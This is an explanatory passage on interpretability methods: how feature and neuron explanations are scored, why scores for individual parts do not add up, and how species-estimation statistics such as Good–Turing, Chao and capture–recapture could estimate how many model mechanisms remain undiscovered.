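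Most later surveys use language models as judges. According to *DECODE* (2026), typical dictionaries have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect manually, and the models that write the explanations are prone to writing unfaithful ones. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports a small survey of this kind on Pythia-70M, which sampled 25 features from each of three dictionaries and matched the samples for how often their features are active. Two AI judges looked at examples of each feature and either proposed a label of one to three words or answered "no clear concept". They labelled 100% of the features from an ordinary SAE, and 96% and 84% of those from two versions of a new design.

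Features are easier to interpret than neurons, but much of the gap between 0.3% and 100% must come from differences between the tests. A neuron's explanation had to predict its activity, whereas a feature passed if a judge could name it.

### From a label to an explanation

A label describes roughly what a part responds to. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets out two stricter requirements for saying that a neuron represents a concept. The neuron should be active on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text, and changing its activity should change what the model does with the concept. Most labels address only the first requirement. As OpenAI points out, a neuron accurately labelled "full stops" might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

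Labels often fail even the first requirement, because people usually write them after looking at the text that activates a part most strongly. For the head that links the two tokens of a year, this text suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999, all of which the model's tokenizer splits into two tokens. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the text nor an analysis of the features involved had suggested this limit.

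Addition is a rare case in which feature labels can be checked against every input in a range. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They found many mistakes in the labels they had previously given the same features from examples of text. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but they had thought it meant "the sum ends in 5" because of the numbers that came next in the examples.

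Suppose this feature is active only when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, which is true of 100 of the 10,000 sums. The mistaken label predicts activity on all 1,000 sums that end in 5. Nine in ten of those predictions are wrong, but no list of strong examples could reveal the error, because the label fits every case in which the feature is active.

The wrong label also hides a step in the computation. A feature like this adds together a contribution from each number and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these two sums use the same four contributions as the first two and can't both fall below the threshold. The model therefore can't get from the separate numbers to a general "sum ends in 5" feature in one step. It needs intermediate features, such as the one for 6 and 9.

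Ameisen and colleagues also found that a label can describe what several features share but omit what distinguishes them. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Many features promote a particular word, but no feature was active on all twelve prompts, so each feature that someone might label "say 'during'" must respond to something narrower. Feature splitting causes this. They consider their labels in general "much too coarse" to match when features are active, and expect the problem to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where nobody can test every possible input as they did for addition.

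Some recent surveys use designs that would catch more of these errors. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model describes each feature from its ten strongest examples and five from each quarter of its range of activity. A different model then uses the description to predict when the feature will be active in other articles. The test includes passages that activate a similar feature but not this one, where a description like "the sum ends in 5" would fail. *From Input to Output* (2026) studied 250 features from five layers of a Gemma model. To pass, an explanation had to describe the feature's effect on the output and score at least 0.8 both on covering the text that activates the feature and on excluding text just outside its range.

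### Feeding explanations back into the model

These tests score features one at a time. Gao and colleagues proposed testing all of a dictionary's explanations together. They predict each feature's activity from its explanation, multiply the feature's direction by the prediction, and add up the results to rebuild the layer's activity. They then insert this reconstruction into the model and measure the loss. The loss can rise if explanations miss a feature's activity, predict activity where there is none, or get its strength wrong, and errors raise the loss more when the feature matters to the output.

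They tried this on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Running GPT-4 on every feature and every token would have been too expensive, so they used a simple program to write the explanations. It takes a passage that activates a feature, finds the shortest ending that still does so, and checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace with a blank. The explanation is a list of short phrases with gaps. For one feature, the phrases were right 97% of the time and caught 56% of the cases in which the feature was active. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

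Before using the predictions, Gao and colleagues multiply those for each feature by the constant that gives the smallest squared error:

c = E[s × a] / E[s²]

where s is the predicted activity, a is the real activity, and E is an average over tokens. The addition feature shows how this treats a label that is too broad. Suppose the feature's activity is 1 on its 100 sums, and the label "the sum ends in 5" predicts 1 on 1,000 sums. Then c = 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. The reconstruction would use the feature at a tenth of its proper strength, mostly on the wrong sums, and would account for only 10% of its activity by squared error. The same label would have looked perfect on the feature's strongest examples.

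With the explanations in place, GPT-2 small did better than it would have if Gao and colleagues had explained only bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). Larger dictionaries with fewer active features did better still. Bigrams are a weak baseline, but lists of phrases are also a crude form of explanation. They cannot express an idea such as "this passage is about pets", so better explanations of the same features might recover much more. The features also limit the result. Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

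### Why scores for parts do not add up

Even if every part of a model had a reliable score, the average would not be the share of the model that anyone understands, partly because some parts matter much more than others. The heads that are easiest to explain may matter least. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' attention patterns with their programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 16% in the best case, which is an increase in loss of about 0.15 nats.

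For comparison, Hayes and colleagues set the output of the same heads to zero. In TinyLlama, this did no more harm than replacing the heads with programs, until about a quarter of the heads were gone. GPT-2 small did about equally well on question-answering tests under either change, up to roughly half of its heads. They conclude that the heads they replaced first were "close to removable". A survey that weighted all heads equally would count an explanation of these heads as much as an explanation of any others.

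The same problem affects features. Suppose that 900 of a dictionary's 1,000 features together account for 10% of its effect on the output, and that researchers can explain 90% of those 900. The other 100 account for 90% of the effect, and researchers can explain 30% of them. In a random sample, about 84% of features would have explanations, but weighted by effect the figure is 36%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* allows for this by testing both a random 100 features and the 100 that do the most damage when ablated.

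Importance also varies from one prediction to the next. Half of the reduction in loss from L10H7, the copy-suppression head whose behaviour McDougall and colleagues explained with a score of 76.9%, comes from 5% of predictions. On most randomly sampled tokens, the head would make little difference.

Measuring importance by ablation runs into self-repair, because other parts can compensate for the one removed. McDougall and colleagues studied this in the indirect-object task by ablating the three main Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output. For every later head, they measured its direct contribution to the right name's lead before the ablation, x, and after it, y. A head's share of the self-repair is

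(y − x) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the later heads. Two copy-suppression heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39%. Normally they lower the score of the name that the Name Mover Heads have copied. Once those heads are gone, there is less to suppress, so the suppression weakens and part of the lead returns. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which attend less to a name when the Name Mover Heads are already copying it. When the copying stops, they attend to the name more and copy it themselves. What triggers the backup heads is only partly clear. Removing the part of the signal that directly predicts the name had little effect on most of them.

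The 39% applies to one narrow task, but the problem it raises for adding up scores is general. Suppose two heads can each do the same job, so that removing either one alone doesn't change the loss, but removing both raises it by 1 nat. If researchers weighted each head by how much the loss rises when it alone is removed, both would have a weight of zero, and the total would leave out the job they do. A poor explanation of one head could also score well if the other head were left intact and compensated for the explanation's errors.

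Errors also accumulate when explanations replace many parts of a model at once. If replacing any one of twelve layers preserved 95% of the model's performance, and these fractions multiplied, replacing all twelve would preserve 0.95¹² = 54%. Real errors could instead partly cancel or amplify one another, but multiplication fits Redwood Research's causal-scrubbing results on induction heads. For each of the five versions of the hypothesis, the product of the separate scores for queries, keys and values is within two percentage points of the measured score for all three together. That model had only two layers and no MLPs, so the match may not hold for larger models.

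The one comparable result for a larger model comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who used a cross-layer transcoder to replace all 17 of the MLP layers in their 18-layer model at once. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but the resulting model matched the original's top prediction on just 50% of test prompts. The features in each layer had to work from activity that the earlier replacements had already distorted. If the layers had contributed equally and their effects had multiplied, each replacement would have preserved the original answer about 96% of the time.

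## Estimating the mechanisms nobody has found

Researchers don't have a complete list of a model's mechanisms, the distinct ways it computes its predictions. Ecologists have the same problem with species, and they estimate how many they have missed from how often they saw each species they did find. If most of the species in a sample turned up only once, there are probably many more to find.

Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for circuits or features, so this example uses an invented survey. Suppose researchers draw 200 prompts at random and identify the main mechanism behind one prediction in each. They find 90 different mechanisms. Sixty occur once, 15 occur twice, and the other 15 account for the remaining 110 prompts.

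### The chance that the next prompt needs something new

The missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn belongs to a kind not yet seen. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, describe it with an urn of coloured balls. After some draws, it is the proportion of balls in the urn whose colour has not yet come up. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953, crediting Alan Turing:

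missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of draws. In the invented survey, the Good–Turing estimate is 60/200 = 30%, so the 90 known mechanisms would include the main mechanism for about 70% of further prompts.

We can see why this works by setting aside one of the 200 prompts and checking whether its mechanism appears among the other 199. The mechanism will be absent only if it occurred once in the whole survey. Repeating this for every prompt gives 60 new mechanisms in 200 tries. The order of random draws doesn't matter, so each prompt set aside is equivalent to a new one drawn after 199 others. The chance of finding a new mechanism hardly changes between the 200th draw and the 201st.

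Similar reasoning puts the chance that the next prompt uses a mechanism seen exactly once so far at 2f₂/n, where f₂ is the number of mechanisms seen twice. Here that is 15%. The 60 mechanisms seen once make up 30% of the sample but probably only 15% of all prompts, because a rare mechanism that appears in a sample at all is over-represented there. One example is also weak evidence for an explanation. If researchers counted a mechanism as known only after seeing it twice, about 45% of further prompts would lack a known mechanism. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses this kind of threshold to estimate how often a deployed machine-learning system will encounter conditions with too few past examples.

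Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives an approximate formula for the error:

mean squared error ≈ [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)] / n

For the invented survey this is (0.15 + 0.21)/200 = 0.0018, so the typical error is about 4 percentage points and the true missing mass is probably between 22% and 38%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a stricter guarantee, which holds however common or rare the mechanisms are. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 36 points for 200 prompts and 5 points for 10,000.

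### How many mechanisms remain

Estimating the number of unseen mechanisms is harder than estimating their combined share of prompts. The usual formula comes from the statistician Anne Chao, and *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* gives it as

number missed ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

In the survey, this is 60²/(2 × 15) = 120, for a total of 90 + 120 = 210 mechanisms.

If all mechanisms were equally common and each turned up λ times on average, the numbers seen zero times, once and twice would be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number unseen would then be f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers seen once and twice. If some mechanisms are rarer than others, this formula gives too low a number, because the rarest are much more likely to be missed than seen once. Statisticians therefore usually treat Chao's estimate, which uses this formula, as a lower bound.

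If there are at least 210 mechanisms, the researchers have seen at most 90/210 = 43% of them. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) interprets the estimate in the same way for catalogues of Gregorian chant. The researchers' survey therefore suggests that the known mechanisms account for about 70% of prompts but at most 43% of all mechanisms.

A simpler formula in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* divides the number of kinds seen by the share of the population they cover. Here it gives 90/0.70 ≈ 129 mechanisms. This is almost certainly too low, because the formula treats unseen mechanisms as being as common, on average, as those already found.

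The survey doesn't set an upper limit on the number of mechanisms. Suppose the model also has 10,000 mechanisms that each appear in one prompt in ten million. Together they account for 0.1% of prompts, and a survey of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of them. They would barely affect the share of prompts explained, but they would raise the total from 210 to over 10,000. Both estimates therefore give little reassurance that the model has no rare and dangerous mechanism.

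### Prompts that use several mechanisms

Most predictions probably depend on more than one mechanism, as the indirect-object circuit does. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) adapts the estimate to samples that can each contain several kinds. The formula is still f₁/n, but f₁ is now the number of mechanisms found in exactly one prompt, and the result is the expected number of new mechanisms in the next prompt, which can exceed 1.

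Suppose the 200 prompts use ten mechanisms each on average, and 300 mechanisms appear in only one prompt. The next prompt should use 300/200 = 1.5 new mechanisms. That is 15% of its ten, so 85% of the mechanisms in a typical prompt would already be known. But if mechanisms occur independently of one another, about 78% of prompts would contain at least one new mechanism, and researchers could fully explain only the remaining 22%.

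Ayed and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most roughly 2W/n, where W is the average number of mechanisms per prompt. Here the bound is 0.1, so the typical error is at most about 0.3 new mechanisms. Their proof assumes that the mechanisms occur independently, which is unlikely in a language model. For example, the heads that detect a repeated name work together with the heads that suppress it. Without independence, the estimate would still be about right on average, but its error could be larger.

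Ayed and colleagues tested the method on genetic variants, of which each person carries many. Because sequencing another genome costs money, they suggest stopping when the expected number of new variants falls below a chosen threshold. Interpretability researchers could use the same rule to decide when to stop analysing prompts.

### Estimating the total from two teams' overlap

Capture–recapture estimates a total by comparing two independent searches. Biologists tag the animals they catch, release them and see how many of the next catch have tags. Suppose one team of researchers finds 40 circuits in a model, another finds 50, and 20 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's circuits. If those circuits are typical, it also found half of all the circuits, so the total is about 100:

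N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of circuits the two teams found, and m is the number both found. Together the teams have found 70 different circuits, which leaves about 30 to find. A correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 99.

The estimate is too low if both teams prefer easy circuits. Suppose a model has 100 easy circuits and 900 that neither team could ever find. The first team finds 40 of the easy ones, the second finds 50, and they have 20 in common, as expected by chance. Their estimate is 100, which is the number of easy circuits but only a tenth of the true total.

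If the teams avoid each other's topics, they will find fewer circuits in common and the estimate will be too high. With only 5 in common, it would be 400. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment that searched a text for citations by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author who uses one doesn't need the other.

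Researchers can't detect these problems from the two lists because the estimate depends on an assumption about how the lists are statistically related, and the data cannot test that assumption (Theodoro, 2026, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*).

### Why published circuits cannot supply the counts

All these estimates require random draws and a rule for deciding when two circuits are the same mechanism. Published circuits provide neither.

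Researchers return to the indirect-object circuit because it is a convenient test case, not because models often use it. They also have a reason to look for new circuits, which make better papers. The number of circuits that appear in just one paper therefore depends on researchers' habits as well as on the model. Dividing that number by the number of papers would at best estimate the chance that the next paper describes a new circuit.

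Even prompts from ordinary text can break the first condition if many come from the same documents. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested the Good–Turing estimate on short word sequences from running text and found errors, which it attributes to the "clumpy behavior" of language. A rare mechanism may likewise appear several times in one document, so it would not count as seen once and the estimated missing mass would be too low.

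The 15 copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from their largest model show how much the second condition matters. If each circuit counts as a separate mechanism, each has been found once and the estimated missing mass is 100%. If they all count as one mechanism, as the researchers concluded, it has been found 15 times and the estimate is 0%. But merging all the circuits found for a task could also be wrong. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of one task in one model, circuits found with different reasonable settings were almost unrelated in function.

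Even a modest number of matching errors would distort the estimates from the invented survey. Suppose 20 of the 60 mechanisms seen once are variants of the most common ones. After merging them, 70 mechanisms remain, 40 of them seen once. The estimated missing mass falls from 30% to 20%, and Chao's estimate of the total number of mechanisms falls from 210 to 123.

The same problem arises in other fields. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to items generated by language models and warns that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate. In microbiology, a misread DNA sequence can look like a new species seen once, so *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* re-estimates the number of species seen once instead of using the raw count.

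### Comparing repeated dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders might seem better suited to capture–recapture, because researchers can train any number of them on the same layer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different random starting point. They matched features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Treating two of these autoencoders as two catches would give an estimated total of 16,384/0.75, or about 22,000 features.

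That total would be unreliable, because features differ greatly in how often they recur. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% had a match in at most 5%. Unequal chances of capture make the estimate too low. But the features that rarely recurred lay in a region of the model's activity that was much the same across dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries often divide up this region differently. If so, many features that look new are other descriptions of the same activity, and the estimate is too high.

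The estimated total also depends on the size of the dictionaries and how long they are trained, both of which researchers choose. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9. Pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 features shared 19.8% of them after training on 200 million activations, and this share had risen during training. Pairs with 2,048 features shared 30.7% after 101 million. If all the features were in use, these overlaps would imply totals of about 83,000 and 6,700 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training.

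The recurrence data are still useful for judging which features matter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing features that rarely recurred across dictionaries raised the loss much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many of the rarely recurring features to allow for their lower activity. A feature that most dictionaries lack therefore probably adds little to a fraction weighted by effect on loss. The experiments cannot measure how much features missing from every dictionary would add.

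### Theorems a model knows but has not stated

The closest application to language models concerns their knowledge rather than their mechanisms. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to name mathematical theorems. They sent each model the same request 30,000 times, asking for 20 names each time, and checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. They counted two names as the same theorem if both led to the same web page, which is a much clearer rule than any available for telling circuits apart.

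They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing method to predict how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many further queries. This method combines the numbers of theorems seen once, twice and so on, up to a limit of six, eight or ten times.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
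| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total was lower. To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and predicted how many theorems appeared only in the hidden part. The predictions were close, but these tests extended the sample at most threefold.

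The totals in the table depend on a hundredfold extrapolation, and some of them can't be right. Li and colleagues also estimated a total for mathematical concepts, a category that includes theorems, lemmas, formulas and other items. This total should be at least as large as the total for theorems, but it was 203 against 241 for DeepSeek-V3 and 478 against 515 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The draws were also not independent, because a model that lists 20 theorems in one answer tends not to repeat itself. Clearer instructions and requests for more names raised the estimated totals, so the study measures the knowledge that a particular prompt can elicit.

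Li and colleagues say the method could in principle count proof techniques, but that it is hard to identify automatically which techniques a proof uses, especially when it combines several. The same is true of mechanisms, and often nobody can identify them at all. Li and colleagues discarded answers they could not verify. A survey that likewise discarded prompts its analysts could not explain would estimate the missing mass only among explainable prompts. Suppose analysts explain 50 of 200 random prompts, and 15 of the mechanisms they find occur only once. The estimated missing mass is again 30% (15/50), but the known mechanisms would cover only 70% of the explainable quarter, or 17.5% of all prompts.
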